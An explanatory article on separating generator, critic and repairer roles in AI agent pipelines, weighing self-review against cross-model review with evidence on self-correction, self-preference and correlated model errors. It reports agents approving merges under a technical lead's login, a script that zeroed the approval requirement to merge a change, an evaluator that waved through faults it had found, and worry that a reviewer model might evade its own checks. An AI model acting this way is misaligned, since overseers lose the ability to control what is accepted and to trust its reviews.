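# Separating the generator, the critic and the repairer in AI agent pipelines

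## The three roles and the ways to separate them

In an AI system organized as a generator-critic-repairer loop, the *generator*, a model or person, produces the first version of a piece of work. The *critic* judges that version and reports what is wrong with it; when the work is code, programmers call the critic a reviewer. The *repairer* changes the work in response to the critique, and is often the generator again. Developers use these loops for database queries, mathematical proofs, web designs and 3D models, but the best-documented cases come from software, where coding agents (language models that edit files and run programs on their own) now write much of the code.

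One reason to automate the critic is that there can be too many code changes for people to read line by line. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that changes to Anthropic's main code base rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

### One small program in the loop

Suppose a weather station needs a function that returns the mean of a day's temperature readings. For a day when the sensor was off, it should return `None`, which in the programming language Python stands for "no value". The generator writes a draft:

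```
def mean_temperature(readings):
    total = sum(readings)
    return total / len(readings)
```

For readings of 4 and 8 degrees the draft returns 6, as it should. On a day without readings the list is empty, its length is zero, and the function crashes because it divides by zero. The critic spots this and asks for `None` in that case. The repairer adds two lines:

```
def mean_temperature(readings):
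    total = sum(readings)
    if not total:
        return None
    return total / len(readings)
```

In Python, `if not total` is true whenever the total is zero. An empty list sums to zero, so the function now returns `None` for a day without readings, as the critic asked. But a day with readings of −5 and 5 also sums to zero. The draft correctly gave a mean of 0 degrees for that day, while the new version returns `None`. The repairer tested the total when it should have tested whether the list was empty (`if not readings`).

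If the critic then rechecks only the problem it reported, it tries the empty list, gets `None` and passes the program. To catch the new error, it would have to look for one in a line written on its own advice, and it may well miss the error if it also assumes that a zero total means no readings. A test with the readings −5 and 5 would expose the error, provided that somebody had written the test and the repairer could not edit it. Whether the loop is worth running depends largely on how often real repairs introduce errors like this and how often the same critic then misses them.

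### The decision to accept

After the second critique, someone or something has to declare the program finished, which is a fourth power separate from writing, criticizing and repairing. In software, this usually happens through a merge. A developer or an agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, reviewers approve it, and the merge adds it to the shared code.

Designers often assign the power to accept work through the rule that ends the loop, perhaps without realizing it. *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025), which covers Google's toolkit for building agents, gives example code for two loops. In one, a generator writes a database query and the loop ends when the critic outputs the word PASS, so the critic decides whether to accept the query. In the other, a critic and a separate refiner polish a draft for at most three rounds, with the refiner going last in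 each round. Unless an agent ends that loop early, it stops after the third round and the final rewrite is accepted without any critic reading it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) makes a related distinction between loops that stop on a judgment of quality and loops that stop when an *outside check* passes, meaning evidence that does not rest on a model's opinion, such as a hidden test, a compiler or a proof checker.

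Even a team with a formal approval rule can lose track of who accepts changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The startup required each change to be approved from an account other than its author's. From October 3 to October 16, 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by an automated update bot, satisfied this rule. Yet in 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the login of the technical lead, Manji. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried an agent's markers. Some of the approvals relayed Manji's own decisions, while Manji had left others to the agents. No record shows which were which, so the startup cannot establish whether a person decided to accept any particular one of the 71 merges.

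During 2026 toolmakers also began to give AI reviewers this power openly. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer that left the approval of pull requests to people. On November 24 the company launched a beta of Claude Ship, which reviews pull requests, handles the fixes and applies the customer's approval policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). The code-hosting platform GitHub lets administrators count an approval by its AI reviewer, Copilot, toward the number that a repository requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the option is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval, so a repair needs a fresh one. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now allows an AI reviewer to approve pull requests from its own maintainers, according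 to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

### Who holds which role

The simplest arrangement uses one model for every role. A team at OpenAI came close to this when it built an internal product with no hand-written code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote each change, reviewed it, asked additional agents for reviews, and made repairs until all the agent reviewers were satisfied. Codex often merged the result too. People could review pull requests but did not have to. Codex also wrote the tests and configured the automated checks, so it helped set every standard its own work had to meet. In five months the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and accumulated about a million lines of code.

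A critic can also make the repair itself. With Bugbot, the reviewer from the coding-tool company Cursor, agents test and propose fixes for the problems Bugbot finds. The user can merge each fix or let the agents push it straight to the branch. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* reports that users merge over 35% of its fixes, but this figure doesn't show how many fixes were correct.

In a third arrangement, the generator also makes the repairs, following the critic's advice, as in Saboo's database example. The roles can also go to three separate parties, which need not be three different models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that runs on a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and cycles through a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Aletheia solved 6 of the 10 research problems in the FirstProof benchmark.

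### Degrees of separation

How separate two roles are depends on what they share. They can share a conversation, model *weights*, or access to the tests and approval rules that are supposed to constrain them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds, and they are the same in every session of the same model.

| Change to the critic | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
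|---|---|---|
| A new prompt | The instruction to produce; the task is now to find fault | The conversation, the weights and the permissions |
| A new session | The conversation, including the generator's reasoning | The weights and the permissions |
| A different model | The shared weights | Overlap in what the models learned; any power to alter the check |
| Different permissions | The power to alter the check or to accept one's own work | Whatever the critic fails to see |
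| A human | Dependence on a model's judgment, if the person really looks | Limited time and attention |

Three terms cover the most common cases. *Self-review* is review by the model that wrote the work, in the same conversation unless stated otherwise. *Fresh-context review* is review by the same model in a new session that does not include the history of how the work was produced. *Cross-model review* is review by a different model, usually from another developer.

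*Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds 3D models by writing programs, gives its critic a separate prompt and context but the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code. Lin and colleagues argue that a model judging its own output carries the assumptions that led to the error. A new session can remove only some of these assumptions, because others come from the weights. It also removes the history of earlier rounds, so a critic in the weather-station example would have no record that `if not total` was a repair and deserved a second look. *Procedura* avoids this by giving the critic a list of what earlier rounds flagged, so that it can confirm the fixes and look for anything they broke. It also allows only one edit per diagnosis. A version without that limit made 15 edits from 2 diagnoses.

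When a critic shares weights with the generator and is also used in training or to oversee models like itself, a further worry is that the model may learn to evade its own checks. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model given different tasks, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they watch for signs of such evasion. They have no clean direct measure of it, so they rely on proxies, such as comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in code written by people.

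Permissions can be combined with the other methods in the table, because a builder can restrict what a model may do without replacing it. When GitHub's Copilot agent writes a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so someone else must approve. The repository's automated workflows also do not run by default when the agent pushes a change, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to check edits to the files that define those workflows especially carefully. By contrast, the agents at the startup that Manji studied worked through an account that could also change the approval rule. On September 29 a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji classes this as a deliberate exception to the startup's control, but the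 agents needed no extra access to carry it out.

A human critic may be less separate from the agents than the human's approval suggests. One of the startup's engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve the changes. The engineer could easily miss anything the agents had missed.

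### Three pipelines in use

Google added a critic to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a process in which the user sets a task, Jules writes a patch, and the critic reads the patch and its description in a single pass. The critic flags problems and leaves Jules to fix them. It can then review the new patch and repeat the process until it finds no more problems. The first version could not call tools, so it judged code without running it. The critic decides only when the user sees the patch. The user decides whether to accept it, and Google advises users to review the code carefully in any case.

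Anthropic described a more elaborate system, or *harness*, in March 2026. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator, which is the critic, must agree. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it on several criteria. If any score is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the generator must repair the work. The generator is therefore also the repairer. The evaluator decides whether to accept the work, but the generator helps decide how it is verified.

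The generator and evaluator both ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and separating them into two agents did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness had to revise the evaluator's prompt several times before its grading seemed reasonable. In Anthropic's comparison, a single agent produced a game maker whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full harness produced one that worked, at more than twenty times the cost. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the evaluator contributed, because it covered only one task, the harness's builder judged the results, and the harness also had a planner that the single agent lacked.

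The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divides the decision to accept a change among several agents, automated checks and people. Wang describes a process in which Claude tests its change and a second agent reviews it in a fresh context before anyone opens a pull request. Other agents then look for bugs, and a further group of agents votes on each finding. A failed automated test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge. Claude makes most of the routine repairs before a person sees the change. A classifier then estimates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. No single change the team introduced could explain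 this on its own, and the revert rate misses errors that nobody has noticed yet.

### Measuring the loop

Two measures describe the critic. *Recall* is the share of wrong outputs that it flags. If ten versions of the temperature function are wrong and the critic objects to eight, its recall is 80%. A *false rejection* is an objection to a correct output, such as a complaint that the function should return 0 on a day without readings when the station asked for `None`. Reducing false rejections usually lowers recall too. Trębacz and colleagues accepted some loss of recall to get fewer false rejections, because developers stop using a reviewer that often objects to correct code.

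The critique's effect depends on *uptake*, the extent to which the repairer acts on it. Authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong outputs that are right after critique and repair. A draft that crashed on the empty list and now tests `if not readings` counts toward it. The *corruption rate* is the share of initially right outputs that end up wrong, as when the repairer acts on the false rejection above and makes a correct function return 0. Whether a loop fixes more outputs than it breaks depends on both rates and on the share of drafts that were right to begin with.

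A *miscorrection* replaces one wrong output with another. The weather-station repair was a miscorrection because the program failed on one kind of day before the repair and on a different kind afterwards. Scoring each day separately would instead give one correction and one corruption, so the unit of scoring matters when comparing experiments. A study that records only whether the final program passes would show no change.

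### Four positions

People who design these loops disagree about what needs separating. Some favor a single model, arguing that a capable model can write, criticize and repair its own work, and that extra parties mostly add cost and lose context. Advocates of cross-model review want a different model as the critic because a model tends to miss the errors it is prone to make. Others want to divide authority, following *separation of duties*, the organizational rule that no one person may carry out every stage of a sensitive task. They don't want any one party to do all three of writing the work, controlling the check and accepting the result. Supporters of outside checks care less about who reviews the work and want a test, a compiler or a proof checker to settle as much as possible.

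## The case for one model in all three roles

A model that reviews its own work has the whole conversation in its context, including what the user asked for and which lines are recent repairs. A different reviewer has only what it is given, and a summary can easily leave out an important detail. A builder who uses one model also has only one to run and maintain.

Models often miss their own mistakes, which is the usual reason for adding a second model. Supporters of the one-model design reply that a model often has the ability to find those mistakes. They attribute the failures to how builders present the work to the model or to gaps in its training, both of which builders can change.

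### What a handover and a second model cost

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measures the risk of passing work from one agent to another. The experiment gave models another agent's wrong draft for questions they had answered correctly on their own. GPT-4o mini then got 26.6% of 64 questions wrong, against 1.6% when the same prompt contained no draft. The rate rose from 1.6% to 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from zero to 4.3% for Kimi K2.6 on 70 questions. An instruction to trust the evidence over the draft made little difference. A mistaken critique from a second model could do similar damage. However, a single model can also mislead itself when it criticizes its own work, and the experiment did not compare the two.

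In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had one model make eight attempts at a math problem and put each attempt through four rounds of rewriting, self-criticism and correction. They then took the most common final answer. For comparison, they had a separate 32-billion-parameter scoring model pick the best of eight unrefined attempts. On 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% by refining its own work and 29.6% when the scoring model chose. A stronger 7-billion-parameter math model did about equally well either way, at 81.6% and 81.0%.

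Refining the eight attempts takes 96 further calls to the model, so this result doesn't show that the one-model design uses less compute. The critic also contributed less than one might infer from the totals. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique but kept the rewriting and correction, the small model still reached 55.6%.

### The early results, 2023 and 2024

The best-known early version of this design is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which gave one model separate prompts to write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it. The revision prompt included all earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. On dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply to its first in 74.6% of cases. On a task that required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%.

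GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critic was the weak part, as ChatGPT's feedback on math solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains grew to more than five points when an outside source revealed whether the current answer was wrong.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined which of the field's favorable results rested on fair comparisons. They argued that a test is fair only if the first draft is the best the model can produce with the information that the critic and repairer will have. Self-Refine's dialogue test fell well short of this standard. The prompt for the first reply asked for a response that was "not interesting" and "not very engaging", and the feedback prompt then had the model score replies on how interesting and engaging they were, so some of the gain came from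 undoing bad instructions. Another method, RCI, used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so it could not spoil an answer that was already right.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed studies up to May 2024 and found no sound evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its own work on general tasks. Huang and others had found that such self-correction can even lower accuracy. The review's exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as listing politicians born in New York, since the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback and after large-scale *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of a task), though many of the successful fine-tuning studies used more than 100,000 examples.

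The original recipe still performs poorly with newer models. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and math problems. The models tested included two *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Mean accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In that game, revision changed 5% of all answers from wrong to right and 38% from right to wrong.

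The same models improved, to 78% and 72%, when they were asked to restate the task instead of criticizing their answers. Each model wrote a template with the variables, the constraints and the type of problem, then solved the task again using the template and its old answer. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, this comparison is also open to question, because the models could have written the template before their first attempt. Still, the weights were the same in both cases, and whether a second pass helped or hurt depended on what the model was asked to do.

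### Training a model to correct itself

A builder who can change the model's weights can also use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic checker scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used it in a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before SCoRe training, its accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when they asked it to look for a mistake and rewrite its solution.

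The researchers first tried fine-tuning on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, but as training went on it got worse at fixing its own, which were different. It also became less likely to change its answers. One version scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same problem. A model can earn full reward by improving a bad first answer or by repeating a good one, and as training went on the model increasingly repeated its first answer.

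SCoRe works against this in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore practices on the kinds of mistakes it normally makes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and α is a positive number that the trainer chooses. The second attempt earns 1 + α if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it leaves a right answer right, 0 if both attempts are wrong, and −α if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

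After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Before it, the second attempt had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The correction rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the corruption rate fell from 30% to about 2%. Nearly all of the change in the second attempt's effect came from spoiling fewer right answers. On short programming tasks, a second model that Kumar and colleagues trained in this way went from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

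Once trained, SCoRe needs no second model or checker, but its training relied on outside checks, namely known answers for the math problems and tests for the programs. Kumar and colleagues also trained it for only one round of correction, and later rounds may help less.

Researchers have since refined how models are trained to correct themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. S²R trains verification and correction separately, and ReVISE teaches a model to verify its own answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports on seven open models trained to prefer flagging and fixing a wrong step over continuing from it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on competition math rose from 55.7% to 58.6%, but about half of that gain came from a preliminary stage that taught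 better reasoning steps without any correction. The more recent Qwen3-8B rose only from 72.9% to 73.5%. One likely reason is that newer models correct themselves more often before this training.

Training also needs examples of the model turning a wrong answer into a right one. When the reward depends only on the final answer, these may be too rare to learn from, a problem that *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) identifies in models that handle images. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly reports that models that could not reason well enough in Korean did not learn to correct their own Korean solutions through reinforcement learning. Training therefore seems to strengthen an ability the model already partly has, which supports using one model in all three roles only for tasks it can already do to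 some extent.

### Errors a model can fix but doesn't

To separate a missing ability from an unused one, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in two different positions. In one version the model's own answer says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the mistake. Tsui defined the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

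If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Small changes removed much of the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%. Tsui found that the typical example in several common fine-tuning datasets contained no words that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "however", while two large datasets written by reasoning models contained many. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on math even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with math, so it had probably learned a habit rather than new facts. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without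 these changes.

These errors were planted, and the result for natural ones is much less encouraging. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The test doesn't show whether the models missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it.

### The same claim in a different message

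Chat software labels each message with a role, such as user, assistant, tool or system. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how much these labels matter. They took a model's solution to a task, inserted a wrong claim into its reasoning (such as 5 × 16 = 96) and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which the model failed to correct the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning.

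In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other four, the researchers added an exact copy of it in a new message:

- a user message that began with "Wait,"
- a user message with nothing but the claim
- a response from a calculator tool
- a memory entry in a system message

The copy was identical byte for byte, and so was the audit request. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items in each.

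| Model and task | Named the error at baseline | Largest increase, in points | Message that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 16.7% | 53.3 | Memory |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0% | 86.7 | Memory |
| gpt-oss-20B, math | 76.7% | 16.7 (not significant) | Plain user or memory |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80.0 | Plain user |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3 | Plain user |
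| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | 16.7 (not significant) | Tool |
| GPT-4o, math | 40.0% | 50.0 | Plain user |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53.3% | 40.0 | Either user message or memory |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, math | 66.7% | 23.3 | Memory |
| Gemma-3-12B, math | 30.0% | 66.7 | Plain user or memory |
| Phi-4-14B, math | 20.0% | 80.0 | Memory |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, math | 53.3% | 30.0 | Memory |

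At least one of the new messages produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of the 12 settings, and the largest increase in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 points. In the other two settings, which showed no significant effect, the models already named most of the errors at baseline. Nine of the ten settings remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best message differed between settings, and a poorly chosen one could have almost no effect. For example, presenting the claim as a calculator's output raised Llama's rate on math by only 3.3 points.

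Repeating a claim might by itself draw attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also placed the second copy inside the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then named the error in 23.3% of the math tasks, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in a memory entry. When the copy had brackets or a neutral tag around it but its role didn't change, the model named the error in 33% to 40% of tasks. When the researchers instead left the claim where it was and warned the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it named the error in only 3.3%.

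However, the experiment measures whether a model names the error, and final answers did not improve when models named it more often. At baseline, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 16.7% of the math tasks but reached the right answer in 76.7%, usually by recalculating without comment. With the memory entry, it named the error in 70.0% and reached the right answer in 80.0%, but the change in right answers was not significant. Llama went from naming no errors to naming 86.7% of them, while its share of right answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, though with 30 items that fall could be due to chance.

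Naming an error is still useful in a loop, because a repairer can't act on a problem that the critic doesn't report. But the experiment supplied the location of the error, and finding it is most of a critic's job. Every planted claim was also wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would reject a correct claim returned to it in the same way. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may be smaller in later ones. In a small additional check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, with or without a new message.

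Telling a model that someone else wrote the work seems to achieve much less. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed models the same answer and attributed it either to them or to another model. The models rated answers labelled as their own 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the matched test of correction, all 34 model versions fixed every wrong answer under either label, so the errors were too easy to reveal a difference. The models also received the answer in a prompt under both labels, which may already have removed the obstacle that Chen and colleagues found. In the handover experiment, too, GPT-4o mini adopted wrong drafts at about the same rate whether they were attributed to "a teammate", to "an unverified tool" or to no source.

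### What the argument predicts

If a model struggles to review its own draft mainly because of where the draft appears in the conversation, a builder can fix this without changing models. In fresh-context review, the same model receives the draft as outside material. If position is the main obstacle, this should catch as many errors as review by a different, equally able model, with no more false rejections. If the different model did better, that would mean some errors come from the first model's weights, and presenting the draft as outside material doesn't help the model catch those.

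A builder can keep the original conversation and present the draft again in a new message, so that the critic still knows what the author intended. If that knowledge is as valuable as supporters of the one-model design believe, they should also expect this critic to do at least as well as one that starts a new session. Giving the competing critics the same drafts would test both predictions.

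## The case for a critic that is a different model

Some of a model's errors come from its weights, which a new prompt or session doesn't change. Advocates of cross-model review argue from three premises. First, a critic adds value only where it catches something the generator missed. Second, a model's mistakes as a generator and as a critic have common causes, such as a false belief learned in training. Third, another model's mistakes have partly different causes. If all three hold, another model should catch more of the generator's errors than the generator itself would.

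In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes, but concedes that a model family that both writes and reviews code may fail to flag the vulnerabilities it tends to write. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree, possibly built on different models, but doesn't measure the risk.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because approving a wrong draft leaves the error in place. But it doesn't by itself justify using a different model. A model that makes a random error may well catch it on a second reading. The case for a different critic rests on the errors that the same model would miss every time.

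### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose a generator gets 10% of cases wrong and a critic would miss an error in 20% of cases. If these two sets of cases are independent, the critic misses a fifth of the generator's errors, leaving undetected errors in 2% of all cases.

Now suppose that half of the author's errors fall in blind spots the critic shares, and that the critic misses all of those and 20% of the rest. Errors then escape in 5% + 1% = 6% of cases, three times as many as with independent blind spots. The table shows the number of cases out of 1,000 with independent blind spots, then with shared ones.

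| | Critic would catch an error | Critic would miss an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author right | 720 → 760 | 180 → 140 | 900 |
| Author wrong | 80 → 40 | 20 → 60 | 100 |

The critic has 200 blind spots in both versions, so a test that planted errors evenly across all the cases would give it 80% recall in both. On the generator's own errors, however, its recall is 80% in the first version and 40% in the second. To know how many errors will escape, a builder has to measure the critic on errors the generator makes.

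Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models that judge the same claims:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero when they are independent. With rates of 10% and 20%, the first term is 2% and the second is 12% × ρ. Sharing half of the author's errors, as in the table, corresponds to a ρ of one third. Joint misses can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, so the worst possible result here is 10%, which occurs when the critic catches none of the author's errors.

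### Whether a model misses its own errors

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from research on *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favor its own output when it acts as a judge. In 2024 Panickssery and others tested models as judges of news summaries. The models tended to favor their own summaries, and this preference rose with a model's ability to recognize its own work. The preference would be justified if a model's summaries were better, but summaries have no answer key to check that against.

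*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more tasks were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified. For example, on math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

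The same model did much worse when the mistake was its own. Given its own wrong answer and a correct one, it chose its own in 86% of the math comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Stronger models tended to show this pattern more, though they made fewer mistakes. Letting a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it favors its own work, or because the question is too hard for it to judge anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, then subtracting the judge's preference for that answer from its preference for its own answer.

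The subtraction greatly reduced the apparent bias. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% probability of being the better choice, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher one. On a helpfulness test, the subtraction lowered Gemma-2-9B's figure from 43.5% to 22.9 points, which is still a large bias. Across 16 models and nine datasets, only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The paper's abstract and introduction define its headline figure of 89.6% differently, so the individual results are a better guide to the size of the effect.

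When researchers separated self-preference from correct judgment of quality and from general weakness as a judge, some self-preference remained, but less than the early figures implied. Both self-preference and weak judgment support the second premise. A critic that didn't write the work may be enough to correct for self-preference, but if a model can't judge the problem, a different model helps only if that model can. These experiments also had models choose between two answers, whereas a critic in a loop usually sees one draft and has to find its faults.

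Self-preference may not disappear as models improve. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Hiding which model wrote an answer seems to do little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own. The comparison depends on the outside judges being right, but it suggests that a model from the same developer is a poor substitute for a critic from a different developer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference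 Bias* (2026) reports a similar family effect among judges that handle images. In nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the related model's output.

### An older test with human programmers

Software engineers tested a version of the third premise long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program independently, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

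John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification without collaborating. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

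Of the 27 versions, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures are not independent, not that extra versions are useless. Programs written separately can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

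### Whether different models make different mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It cites one study in which nine models from several developers made broadly the same coding errors, and another in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

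*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

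These percentages leave out every question that at least one of the two models got right, so they do not show how often two models are wrong together. They still matter for review because a critic is likely to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself, but may object to one that differs from its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own developer.

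More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. On HELM, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by about 5.5. If this continues, the best available critics will also be the ones whose remaining errors most resemble the generator's, though there will be fewer errors to catch.

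Research from 2026 shows how far the correlation falls when the second model is less closely related to the first. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave exam-style questions to 15 models from nine developers. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product data for online shops. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and each error is the size of the gap between the estimate and the true value.

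| Work and task | Closer pairs | Error correlation | More distant pairs | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | Same family | 0.36 | Different families | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Same family | 0.53 | Different families | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Same family | 0.40 | Different families | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | Same family | 0.53 | Different families | 0.34 |
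| *Shared Item-Level Error*, estimates | Same model | 0.91 | Different models | 0.59 |

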